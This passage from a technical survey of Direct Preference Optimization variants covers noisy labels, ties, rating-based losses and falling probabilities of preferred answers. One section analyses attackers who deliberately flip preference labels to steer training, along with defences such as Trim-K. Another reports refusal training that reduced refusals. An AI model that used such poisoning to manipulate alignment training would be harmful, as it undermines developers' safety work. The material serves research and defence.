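Llama 2 13B Chat judged the smaller model's outputs and GPT-4 judged the larger one's, and the paper gives no error bars. The results show that robust DPO can score higher on real data, but not that correcting wrong labels caused the improvement. The robust loss also keeps widening gaps after DPO's gradient has become small, while the conservative loss stops at a fixed gap. If the DPO run had trained too little, the three losses would finish in the same order even with perfect labels.

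### CompassDPO at 0 to 30% flips

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, compared these losses at several flip rates. Their own method, CompassDPO, changes how much each pair contributes to a training step. For a few pairs that the policy most strongly contradicts, it uses

(1 − w) · L(u) + w · L(−u)

CompassDPO uses the conservative loss with a separate flip rate w for each pair, and caps the average w in a batch at 0.3. It also pulls the highest 30% of losses in each batch towards a threshold, which shrinks those pairs' gradients without removing the pairs.

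The mixing begins only after 30% of training. Starting it at the beginning noticeably reduced performance, sometimes to below DPO's. The researchers attribute this to early gaps that reflect a temporary stage of training. Any method that relies on the policy's own judgement is likely to have the same problem.

They trained Pythia 2.8B on about 26,900 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers to harmful or risky prompts, and flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. In the table, the first number is the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 mini judged safer than the dataset's chosen answer. The second is the percentage of prompts that led to an unsafe answer, according to the safety classifier MD-Judge. The untuned model scored 40.2 / 73.3.

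| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 / 57.1 | 45.1 / 60.8 | 43.2 / 66.3 | 41.8 / 69.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 45.3 / 60.3 | 44.4 / 66.2 | 43.9 / 67.0 | 42.7 / 71.3 |
| IPO | 45.3 / 61.7 | 43.6 / 62.5 | 43.4 / 65.9 | 42.2 / 68.8 |
| Robust DPO | 46.5 / 57.8 | 46.3 / 59.0 | 44.1 / 60.9 | 43.0 / 65.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 / 17.0 | 56.6 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 24.6 | 52.9 / 32.0 |
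| CompassDPO | 59.9 / 13.0 | 58.2 / 17.0 | 56.5 / 18.9 | 55.1 / 22.1 |

CompassDPO and Dr. DPO are far ahead in every column, but they have most of that lead even without added flips. As flips increase from 0 to 30%, CompassDPO's lead over DPO in win rate shrinks from 15.7 points to 13.3, while the gap in unsafe answers grows from 44 points to 47. Resistance to the added flips therefore can't explain most of the difference. The original labels may contain many errors, or DPO may have trained poorly with these settings, since its win rate barely exceeded the untuned model's.

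Liu and colleagues used β = 0.1, the same learning rate and one epoch for every preference loss. They followed the original papers for settings specific to each older method, so the flip rate assumed in robust DPO may not have matched the one they injected. They tested CompassDPO's sensitivity to its settings on the PKU-SafeRLHF test split, which gives their method an advantage.

The table comes from researchers who had less reason to favour one older loss over another, so it is a useful check on robust DPO's success with film reviews. Robust DPO's advantage here was small. With 30% of the preference labels flipped, its win rate was 1.1 points higher than DPO's, with a standard error of about 0.9 points on each score, and its rate of unsafe answers was 3.4 points lower.

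Larger models gave clearer differences, again without adding flipped labels. On Llama 3 8B, the win rates were 59.5% for conservative DPO, 69.2% for DPO and 82.1% for robust DPO. The order was the same on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, and in Chowdhury and colleagues' dialogue experiment. This fits the explanation that robust DPO benefits from pushing the model harder. Training DPO with a smaller β or for longer would help test this.

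Liu and colleagues also tried removing the highest-loss pairs from each batch instead of reducing their influence. With Llama 3.2 3B, removal slightly lowered the rate of unsafe answers, but it also lowered scores on tests of knowledge and conversation and made the model refuse more harmless requests, so some of the removed pairs were evidently useful. CompassDPO itself refused harmless requests more often than DPO, though less often than Dr. DPO, so part of its safety gain may come from greater caution.

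### Guarantees against deliberate flips

An attacker can choose which labels to swap, so random flips are a poor model of an attack. Yang and colleagues study defences that limit the damage from any set of up to K flips. They assume a log-linear policy, so the gradient for each pair is a multiple of v, the difference between the two answers' features. A correct label gives the gradient −β · σ(−u) · v, and a swapped one gives +β · σ(u) · v. Swapping a label therefore changes the gradient by βv, whatever the policy's current parameters.

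The defender can therefore calculate before training how much flipping each label would change the gradient, without knowing which labels are wrong. Trim-K removes the K pairs whose possible effect, β‖v‖, is largest, while Soft-Trim-K keeps them with reduced weights. If N is the number of pairs and δ is the largest effect among those that remain after Trim-K, the remaining flips change the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K). Removing correctly labeled pairs adds another error, which Yang and colleagues also bound.

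These bounds imply limits on how far the trained policy can end up from one trained on clean data. The limits hold only if training stays within a bounded region, and they can be loose when the loss has little curvature. K must also be at least the true number of flips for the guarantee to hold, but setting it too high discards more good data. In a neural network, v changes during training, so the proof doesn't carry over directly.

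Yang and colleagues tested the defences on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit. Their policy was a linear model on fixed sentence embeddings, not a full language model. The table shows the KL divergence between each trained policy and one trained with DPO on clean labels, so lower is better. K was 48,000, or 30% of the pairs.

| Training labels | DPO | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
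|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 30% flipped at random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| 30% flipped, largest effects | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that it removes, because the only remaining harm was the loss of those pairs. It made little difference when the flips were random. Trimming alone didn't help against an attack that steered training towards a chosen policy. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters did help, and with that penalty in place, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118. These figures measure distance from the policy trained on clean data, not the quality of the answers.

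The same number of flips moved the DPO policy nearly four times as far when they fell on the pairs with the largest effects. The flip rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the harm, which limits what experiments with random flips can show. Honest mistakes are probably most common when two answers are hard to tell apart. If such answers also have similar features, each mistake changes the gradient only slightly, and random flips would overstate the damage from honest mistakes. A shared bias could do more damage than random flips at the same rate, because its errors all push in one direction.

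## Ties and small differences in quality

A tied pair has no preference to record, unlike a pair with a flipped label, where a real preference is recorded backwards. DPO still requires one answer to be marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the two answers' probabilities of winning sum to one, leaving no probability for a tie.

### What happens to tied pairs in practice

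Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that annotation guidelines usually rule out ties, so annotators have to choose one answer. Some developers discard close pairs after collection. For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs whose chosen answer had been rated better or significantly better than the rejected one. The Qwen2 developers sampled several answers to each prompt and paired the ones that a reward model ranked highest and lowest.

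A developer can also break ties at random or keep the dataset's existing label. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, found a tied pair labeled with a winner in a widely used version of UltraFeedback. Two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois give much the same facts in a different order, and GPT-4 scored both 8.5, but one is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

DPO treats a tied or nearly tied pair the same way as a clear win. Every pair's weight starts at 0.5, and the update always favours the response labelled as the winner. If the pair in the worked example were a tie, DPO would still widen its gap beyond 3.

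Random tie-breaks do less harm than this suggests. With u as the scaled gap and L(u) as the DPO loss, as before, the average loss over the two possible labels is ½L(u) + ½L(−u), which is lowest at u = 0. Training on many similar ties with random winners therefore keeps the gap near zero. This averaging fails if the network memorises individual pairs, because each pair has the same labelled winner in every epoch. It also fails if the tie-breaks share a bias, such as one towards longer answers.

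### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties decades ago. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that a judge can't perceive very small differences, and they introduced a threshold α below which the judge declares a tie:

P(y_w wins) = σ(u − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(u − α) · σ(−u − α)

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a different requirement. The odds of one answer winning against the other winning should stay at e^u, as in Bradley–Terry, however many ties there are. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. This gives

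P(y_w wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u) + 2ν · e^(−u/2))

P(tie) = 2ν · e^(−u/2) / (1 + e^(−u) + 2ν · e^(−u/2))

where ν controls how common ties are. Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when their parameter is zero.

Chen and colleagues assume that equally good answers tie half the time, which means α = log 3 and ν = 1. When the scores are equal, u is 0. Under Rao–Kupper, each answer then wins with probability 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4, and they tie with probability (9 − 1) · 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/2. Under Davidson, each wins with probability 1/(1 + 1 + 2) = 1/4, and they tie with probability 2/4. The models diverge as the gap grows. Each cell below gives the chances of a win, a tie and a loss for the higher-scoring answer.

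| Scaled gap u | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / – / 50% | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 2 | 88% / – / 12% | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 6 | 99.8% / – / 0.2% | 99.3% / 0.7% / 0.1% | 90.7% / 9.0% / 0.2% |

At a gap of 2, the Davidson model keeps the Bradley–Terry odds of 7.4 to 1 in favor of the better answer, while the Rao–Kupper model raises them to 16.5 to 1. The Davidson model also makes ties between quite unequal answers more likely, because its tie probability decays exponentially at half the rate of Rao–Kupper's as the gap grows.

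### Losses built from the two models

Deriving DPO requires a preference model that depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both extensions meet that condition. Chen and colleagues label each pair as a win or a tie and minimise the negative log-probability of that label. They call the resulting methods DPO-RK and DPO-D.

If W(u) is a model's loss for a win, its loss for a tie is

DPO-RK:  W(u) + W(−u) − log(e^(2α) − 1)

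DPO-D:  ½W(u) + ½W(−u) − log 2ν

Up to a constant, each loss therefore treats a tied pair as a win for both answers at once. DPO-RK counts each win fully, and DPO-D counts each as half a win. Both tie terms are lowest when the scaled gap u is 0. At u = 2, the DPO-RK term narrows the gap with a weight of 0.67 and the DPO-D term with a weight of 0.23, while ordinary DPO would widen it further with a weight of 0.12.

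With ν = 1, Davidson's win probability simplifies to σ(u/2)², so W(u) equals 2L(u/2), which is twice the DPO loss at half the β. A developer can therefore reproduce DPO-D with ordinary DPO code by halving β and entering every tied pair in both orders at half weight. The factor of two hardly matters with an optimiser that rescales gradients, such as the RMSProp used in these experiments.

### Adding ties in translation and summarisation

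Chen and colleagues tested the losses on three tasks. For Chinese–English and French–English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model, and scored them with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human one. The best and worst translations of each sentence formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half the combined data consisted of ties. The training sets had about 16,000 pairs for Chinese and 800 for French.

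The third task was summarising Reddit posts with Pythia 2.8B. The dataset has no quality scores, so the researchers trained a DPO model on all of it and, for each prompt, treated the pair with the smallest implied reward gap as a tie. This produced about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the pairs. PairRM, a small ranking model, compared the generated summaries with 256 human-written ones.

They trained each loss at a range of β values. The table gives the best score on each task, followed by the KL divergence from the reference model. Where several runs share the best score, it shows the one with the lowest divergence. It leaves out a Chinese run at β = 0.1 that scored 67.7 but produced translations three times too long.

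| Training | Chinese, BLEURT / KL | French, BLEURT / KL | Summaries, win rate / KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 61.6 / 0 | 74.8 / 0 | 37.5 / 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 / 29.0 | 76.5 / 10.7 | 71.5 / 57.1 |
| DPO, ties added as wins | 66.6 / 18.2 | 76.4 / 8.5 | 69.5 / 70.7 |
| DPO-RK, ties added | 67.1 / 11.7 | 76.6 / 13.3 | 68.0 / 12.5 |
| DPO-D, ties added | 67.1 / 13.3 | 76.6 / 10.3 | 71.5 / 54.1 |

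Adding ties to ordinary DPO slightly lowered the best score on every task. The drop in quality was more consistent at matched KL divergence, and Chen and colleagues conclude that ties hurt DPO's task performance. The two new losses avoided most of the drop. On the Chinese task, they matched DPO's best score with less than half the divergence. On summaries at a divergence of about 10, DPO-D won 67.2% of comparisons and DPO trained on clear pairs won 63.7%, but the standard error is about 3 points.

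Including ties in the training data also kept ordinary DPO closer to the reference model in most runs at the same β. If annotators would split evenly on a pair, the optimal DPO policy keeps the ratio of the two answers' probabilities the same as in the reference model. The training curves are consistent with this explanation. With ties in the data, the reward gap grew far less on clear pairs and hardly changed on tied pairs.

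DPO-D with a given β is the same as DPO with half that β, so the published runs can be compared more cleanly, with the treatment of ties as the only intended difference. Each row below uses one effective β, and the DPO-D run in that row has its β set to twice that value.

| Task and effective β | Clear pairs only | Ties as wins | Ties in both orders (DPO-D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, 0.5 | 66.5 / 51.0 | 66.4 / 15.5 | 67.0 / 10.1 |
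| French, 0.5 | 76.2 / 16.7 | 76.3 / 22.0 | 76.6 / 10.3 |
| Summaries, 0.05 | 70.3 / 60.3 | 63.3 / 35.4 | 71.5 / 54.1 |

On all three tasks, entering each tied pair in both orders gave a better score than naming a winner. It sharply reduced the divergence in translation, where half the pairs were ties, but not in summarisation, where few were. These are single runs with one random seed, and some neighbouring runs gave erratic results. On French, for example, DPO-D at β = 0.5 produced translations more than four times too long.

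Other results on French are less favourable to the new losses. On COMET, a second translation metric, DPO's best score was 86.5 with or without ties, compared with 86.3 for DPO-D and 86.1 for DPO-RK. Chen and colleagues say that a larger β prevents overlong translations, but DPO-RK's length ratio on French rose from 1.05 at β = 0.2 to 1.57 at β = 1.2. The Chinese comparison also slightly favours the new losses, because DPO on clear pairs scored best at the largest β tried, 1.55, and its divergence was still falling.

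### Recognising ties

The researchers also tested whether the trained policies could tell ties from clear preferences in 7,960 new Chinese–English pairs, half of each kind. They classified each pair by its most likely outcome under the Rao–Kupper model. At β = 0.1, DPO trained on clear pairs correctly classified 87.1% of the clear pairs and 33.1% of the ties. Adding ties to the training data and treating them as wins gave 72.0% and 62.1%, while DPO-RK reached 74.5% and 71.7%.

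When a policy was trained with DPO on only clear pairs, the reward gaps between tied translations averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13.2. A gap of 13 implies odds of more than 400,000 to 1, so the policy strongly favored some translations over others that BLEURT scored almost equally. With DPO-RK, the standard deviation was 1.3.

All these ties come from metrics or models, so a summary pair with a small DPO reward gap may be a real tie or a clear preference that DPO failed to learn. To check, the researchers reversed the labels on the tied summaries and trained DPO again at β = 0.3. The win rate was 60.9% with the reversed labels, 58.6% with the original labels and 63.7% without the ties. Reversing the labels made no measurable difference, as one would expect if the ties were real.

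### TODO

Tie-rank Oriented DPO (TODO), from Guo and colleagues, uses the same Rao–Kupper losses as DPO-RK but with a smaller threshold, α = 0.5. At this threshold, equal answers tie only 24% of the time. A tie is not the most likely outcome at any gap, because α would have to be above log 2 (about 0.69) for that to happen.

They trained supervised versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs for three epochs. The share of pairs with equal GPT-4 scores ranged from 0 to 30%, and these ties replaced clear pairs instead of adding to them. The table shows the average over six benchmarks of knowledge and commonsense reasoning.

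| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 69.3 | 69.3 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO has the higher average in every row, but its handling of ties can't be the main reason. Its largest lead, 4.8 points on Mistral, comes from data without ties, where TODO is just DPO with a constant margin of 0.5. Replacing 10% of the clear pairs with ties in which one response was still labeled the winner improved DPO by more than 4 points, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A more likely explanation is that DPO was unstable on Mistral at these settings, which were the same for both losses. On Llama 3, no run beat the starting model by 0.1 points or more.

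Guo and colleagues ran another experiment on Mistral, adding other methods and a second dataset. In that dataset, people voted on Chatbot Arena conversations, and 17% of the votes were ties. The first number is accuracy on held-out preference pairs, and the second is the MT-Bench score.

| Loss | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena, no ties | Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
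| DPO | 76.4 / 5.94 | 75.0 / 5.55 | 77.5 / 5.50 | 76.3 / 5.71 |
| SimPO | 77.8 / 5.56 | 76.4 / 5.69 | 76.3 / 5.21 | 76.3 / 5.28 |
| TODO | 77.2 / 5.85 | 76.4 / 5.96 | 76.8 / 5.52 | 78.5 / 5.83 |

TODO has the best MT-Bench score in both columns with ties. The UltraFeedback accuracies are computed on 1,500 pairs and have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so most of the differences between them are too small to interpret.

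### A target margin is half of Rao–Kupper

The Rao–Kupper loss for a win, −log σ(u − α), has the same form as a loss with a target margin, such as SimPO's. Chen and colleagues note that it also matches DPO with a fixed offset. In the Rao–Kupper model, the margin α moves probability from wins to ties, and for tied pairs in the data, the tie term pulls the two answers' scores closer.

A margin loss also favors a wider gap between the two answers, but it has no term for ties to offset this. If a dataset labels a tie as a win, a margin of log 3 gives that pair a starting weight of 0.75, compared with 0.5 in DPO, so training favors the nominal winner more strongly. The margin also widens the gap for pairs on which annotators disagree. If 80% of annotators prefer one answer and ties aren't allowed, the average loss is lowest at a scaled gap of 1.39 for DPO and 2.24 with the margin.

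Breaking ties at random partly fixes this. The average of a margin loss over both labels of a tied pair is ½W(u) + ½W(−u), which is half of DPO-RK's tie term. A separate tie term therefore matters most when the tie-breaks are biased in the same direction or the network memorises individual pairs. On UltraFeedback, adding ties lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points for SimPO and 0.8 for TODO, but this difference is too small to show that TODO's tie term helped.

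### Offsets that vary by pair

Many datasets use ratings to record how much answers differ in quality. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed DPO with an offset (ODPO) in 2024. Guo and colleagues write its loss as −log σ(u − Δ), where the offset Δ depends on the scores of the two answers, so a much better answer needs a larger margin over the other. On UltraFeedback without ties, they found that ODPO performed about the same as DPO, with accuracy of 76.8 against 76.4 and MT-Bench scores of 5.95 against 5.94.

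Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, derive a similar loss from the RLHF objective. They add the rating to the annotator's hidden reward, weighted by β/β₁, and repeat the steps that lead to DPO. With Δr for the chosen answer's rating minus the rejected one's, their Rating DPO (RDPO) is

L_RDPO = −log σ( u − (β/β₁) · Δr )

A smaller β₁ makes RDPO rely more on the ratings. At β = β₁ = 0.1, a rating gap of 1 raises the worked pair's weight from 0.43 to 0.67, and a gap of 3 raises it to 0.94. If the ratings are equal, RDPO reduces to DPO and still trains the model to prefer the nominal winner. ODPO does the same when its offset is zero, so neither loss solves the problem of ties. Guo and colleagues suggest adding a Rao–Kupper tie term to ODPO with the same Δ, but when Δ is 0 that model gives ties zero probability, so the loss on a tied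 pair is infinite.

Other losses use the rating gap as a target for the policy's own gap. Distilled DPO fits u to Δr by squared error and ignores the preference label. Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) matches the win probability implied by the policy to the one implied by the ratings. For equal ratings both losses are lowest at u = 0, as a tie-aware loss should be. Viano and colleagues also combine this idea with DPO in ML-RDPO, named after maximum likelihood:

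L_ML-RDPO = −log σ(u) + (Δr − u)² / (2V)

V, the assumed variance of the ratings' errors, is set to 1/100, which makes the rating term dominant. The preference label can then move the loss's minimum by at most 0.01 from the rating gap, so ML-RDPO is almost the same as Distilled DPO at this setting.

### What accurate ratings can add

Labels alone give little information about the size of a large difference in reward. If one answer's reward is higher by 5, the other wins only about once in 150 comparisons, so an annotator would have to make hundreds of comparisons to distinguish a difference of 5 from one of 7. A rating can give the size of the difference directly.

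The bounds that Viano and colleagues prove have this structure. Let R be the largest possible reward and N the number of pairs. The guaranteed shortfall from the best policy is the square root of a factor for how well the data cover good answers, multiplied by the following error (with further shared factors left out):

DPO:  R² · e^(4R) / N

ML-RDPO:  min( R² · e^R, R² + V ) / N

RDPO:  the smaller of DPO's error and the ratings' own squared error

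For R = 5 and accurate ratings, the minimum in the ML-RDPO bound is about 25, compared with about 3,700 for the ranking-only alternative. These bounds are upper limits on the error, so DPO may do better than its bound, although other researchers conjecture that the exponential factor is unavoidable with offline labels. In the RDPO bound, the ratings' error doesn't shrink as pairs are added, so ratings help RDPO most when there are few pairs or the ratings are very accurate.

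The assumptions are demanding. The labels must follow Bradley–Terry, the answers must come from one fixed distribution, and the policy must be able to represent the optimum for any bounded reward. The RDPO bound also requires setting β₁ from the ratings' true error, which nobody knows in practice. For ML-RDPO, the rating gaps must have Gaussian errors around the true gap, and those errors must be independent of the preference label. UltraFeedback's labels come from the same GPT-4 scores as its ratings, so its rating errors are not independent of its labels.

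Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO ranked first in three of the six model-benchmark pairs and second or third in the rest. ML-RDPO ranked first in two and RPO in one, while DPO, IPO, SimPO and Distilled DPO never ranked first.

Some of RDPO's lead may come from a lower effective β instead of the ratings. If the ratings equal the true rewards and β = β₁ = 0.1, the optimal RDPO policy is the same as DPO's at β = 0.05, and several studies have found that DPO does better on chat with β below 0.1. The researchers tried five values of β₁ on one model but kept β at 0.1 for most methods. Similarly, some of ML-RDPO's lead over Distilled DPO may come from the learning rate, because the two losses are nearly identical at V = 1/100 and Distilled DPO was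 trained at a lower rate.

### Wrong and missing ratings

To test robustness, Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings on 10% or 30% of pairs and trained Llama 3.1 8B with RDPO. Performance fell quickly at β₁ = 1/40 but hardly changed at β₁ = 1/10. Adding random noise to the ratings had a similar effect.

The difference follows from the formula. In RDPO, the label sets the direction of the update, so a swapped rating can't reverse it but can reduce the pair's weight to almost zero. In the worked example with a true rating gap of 1, a swap lowers the weight from 0.67 to 0.21 at β₁ = 1/10 and from 0.98 to 0.01 at β₁ = 1/40. In ML-RDPO, a swapped rating moves the target to −1, which outweighs a correct label when V is small.

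ML-RDPO can skip the rating term on pairs without ratings. On Mistral 7B, it still beat DPO when only half the training pairs had ratings.

### The case for filtering out close pairs

Filtering out ties is simpler than using any of these losses, and the evidence mostly supports it for ordinary DPO. Removing ties improved DPO's best score on all three of Chen and colleagues' tasks, even in summarisation, where a DPO model had identified the ties without human help. On UltraFeedback, DPO without ties also did about as well as TODO with them (accuracy was 76.4 for both, and MT-Bench scores were 5.94 for DPO and 5.96 for TODO). Filtering also helps when two answers are similar in wording as well as quality, because training on such pairs can make both answers less likely.

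Discarding ties wastes comparisons the developer has paid for. A filter based on a model's reward gap may also remove difficult pairs in which one response really is better. In translation, including ties kept the policy closer to the reference, and discarding them loses that effect, although a larger β can partly replace it.

The Arena data are the best test of whether ties are worth keeping, because people labeled the ties themselves. On these data, TODO with ties scored higher than DPO without them, by 1 point in accuracy and 0.33 on MT-Bench. But ordinary DPO's MT-Bench score also rose when the ties were entered as wins, so the gain may come as much from the extra or different conversations as from the loss. A developer who already has tie labels can easily test whether ties help by running DPO with each tie entered in both orders and comparing it with DPO on the clear pairs alone, tuning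 β for each.

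## Falling probabilities of preferred answers, and over-optimisation

The DPO loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. In the worked pair, suppose training moves the chosen answer's log-probability from −120 to −125 and the rejected one's from −60 to −70. The log-ratios are then −5 and −10, so the chosen answer is about 148 times less likely than under the reference model. But the gap between the log-ratios is 5, which gives a loss of 0.474 at β = 0.1, down from 0.693 before training. This is also lower than the 0.554 in the original example, where the chosen answer had become more likely.

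*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where training reduces the loss but leaves the average log-probability of the chosen answers lower than it started. In a training run plotted in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen answer's log-probability rises slowly at first and then declines, while the rejected answer's falls throughout.

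The policy would almost never produce the chosen answer word for word anyway, so its behaviour depends on which other answers gain or lose probability along with that one.

### How one update can lower both answers

Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π(y_w) and log π(y_l). A small step of gradient descent on one DPO pair changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

Chosen:  ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

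Rejected:  g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²

The product g_w · g_l is large when the same parameter changes raise the log-probabilities of both answers. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement. Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, so their product is 1.2. The chosen answer's log-probability then changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected answer's by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8, so both fall while the gap between them widens.

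For a single pair, the chosen answer's probability can fall in this way only if the rejected answer has the longer gradient, because the inner product of the two gradients can't exceed the product of their lengths. Long answers tend to have long gradients, since they add up contributions from more tokens, and improbable tokens contribute more than probable ones. The condition doesn't depend on the curve applied to the gap, so DPO, IPO and the hinge loss can all have this problem while they are widening the gap.

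### Training on one prompt

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on having many training examples or on the supervised training stage. Razin and colleagues showed that it can happen without any of these. They used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and each answer was a single token. After one epoch of supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten prompts, and some of the tokens whose probability rose.

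| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gained, same meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Yes, yes | – |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No | Yes, yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Yes, yes | – |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, Yes | – |
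| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

(A word can gain at its own expense in this table because the vocabulary has separate tokens for it with and without a leading space.)

When the two answers were opposites, probability moved to other spellings of the chosen word, which Razin and colleagues call benign displacement. When the answers were similar, some probability moved to words with the opposite meaning, which they call catastrophic displacement. They found much the same with IPO, and with base models that had not gone through the supervised stage.

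### Similar hidden representations

The explanation is in how a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the prompt and the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding, whose dot product with the hidden embedding determines how likely the token is to come next.

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction removes much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning. With made-up vectors of (2, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", the difference is (−1, 2), and its dot products with the three vectors are 0, −5 and 4. "Yes" gains most, and "No" loses probability because its score doesn't change. Training also changes the token vectors, which helps "No", so whether its probability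 falls depends on which effect is larger.

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Razin and colleagues simplify their analysis into a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

S_w and S_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. The score has the same form as the gradient condition above, with embeddings in place of gradients. A high score predicts a fall in the chosen answer's probability. Computing the score takes one pass through the dataset and no training.

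They tested the score on UltraFeedback by training three models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen answers' log-probabilities fell more with subsets that had higher CHES scores, and rose with subsets that had low scores. The pattern also held on the AlpacaFarm dataset and with IPO. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the answers and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

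Length explains some of the CHES score's success. Nearly all the hidden embeddings they examined pointed in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected answer raises the score. If every embedding were the same unit vector, the worked pair would score 100 · 50 − 100² = −5,000, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels would give 50 · 100 − 50² = +2,500. This may help explain why Lu and colleagues' DPO model deteriorated on pairs whose chosen answer was shorter. Neither of the simpler measures directly accounts for the difference in length, so the test doesn't show how much CHES adds to comparing lengths alone.

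### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They had each model generate two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and if both answers were of the same kind, the ranking model PairRM chose between them. They trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts.

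Refusal rates on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT, with similar drops on the held-out prompts. The training data contained no helpfulness examples that could explain this. The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training made the preferred refusals less likely, and some of their probability shifted to answers that complied.

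Both answers in these pairs do what the developer wants, so the pairs are ties in the sense of the previous section. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results. Training on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training separately on pairs of two compliant answers.

They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. DPO on this small set raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more lowered refusal rates again. Adding a supervised term on the chosen answer to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, although refusals rose less than with filtering.

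The low-scoring pairs were mostly those with one refusal and one compliant answer. A developer whose data labels answers as refusals or compliant could probably get much of the benefit by discarding pairs with two answers of the same kind, without computing embeddings. CHES is more useful when there are no labels to identify the pairs that are too similar. The evidence for filtering comes from DPO on a single narrow task, and discarding 85% to 95% of the data would be a serious loss in general chat training.

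### When the fall is harmless

A lower probability for the chosen answer can be a normal result of learning. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use an argument based on the supervised stage. If that stage trained the reference policy on the chosen answers, they resemble samples from the reference. The average log-ratio over such samples is

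average of log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The average log-ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference's, taken over answers sampled from the reference, becomes negative after any change to the policy. For example, suppose the reference gives two good answers a 50% chance each and training moves them to 80% and 20%. The average log-ratio is ½ · log 1.6 + ½ · log 0.4 ≈ −0.22, even if the change is an improvement. In the reported experiments, win rates at first rose as the chosen answers became less likely, and fell only after those answers' probabilities had dropped further.

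This argument doesn't show that every fall is harmless. It depends on the assumption that the reference model closely matches the chosen answers, and it implies only that their average probability should drop, not that the lost probability will move to good answers. Razin and colleagues point out that few answers to a mathematics problem are correct, so almost any displacement is harmful. They think displacement is often benign in open-ended chat, where many answers are acceptable.

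Preference labels alone are not enough to determine whether a fall in the preferred answer's probability is a mistake. Viano and colleagues note that both answers in a pair may be bad, in which case a model should learn to avoid both. Lowering both probabilities would be a mistake if both answers were good.

Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO- and IPO-type losses and also found that giving the training answers a higher probability isn't always better. Models that did so memorised facts better, but a slightly lower probability tended to make output more diverse and improve performance on unfamiliar prompts.

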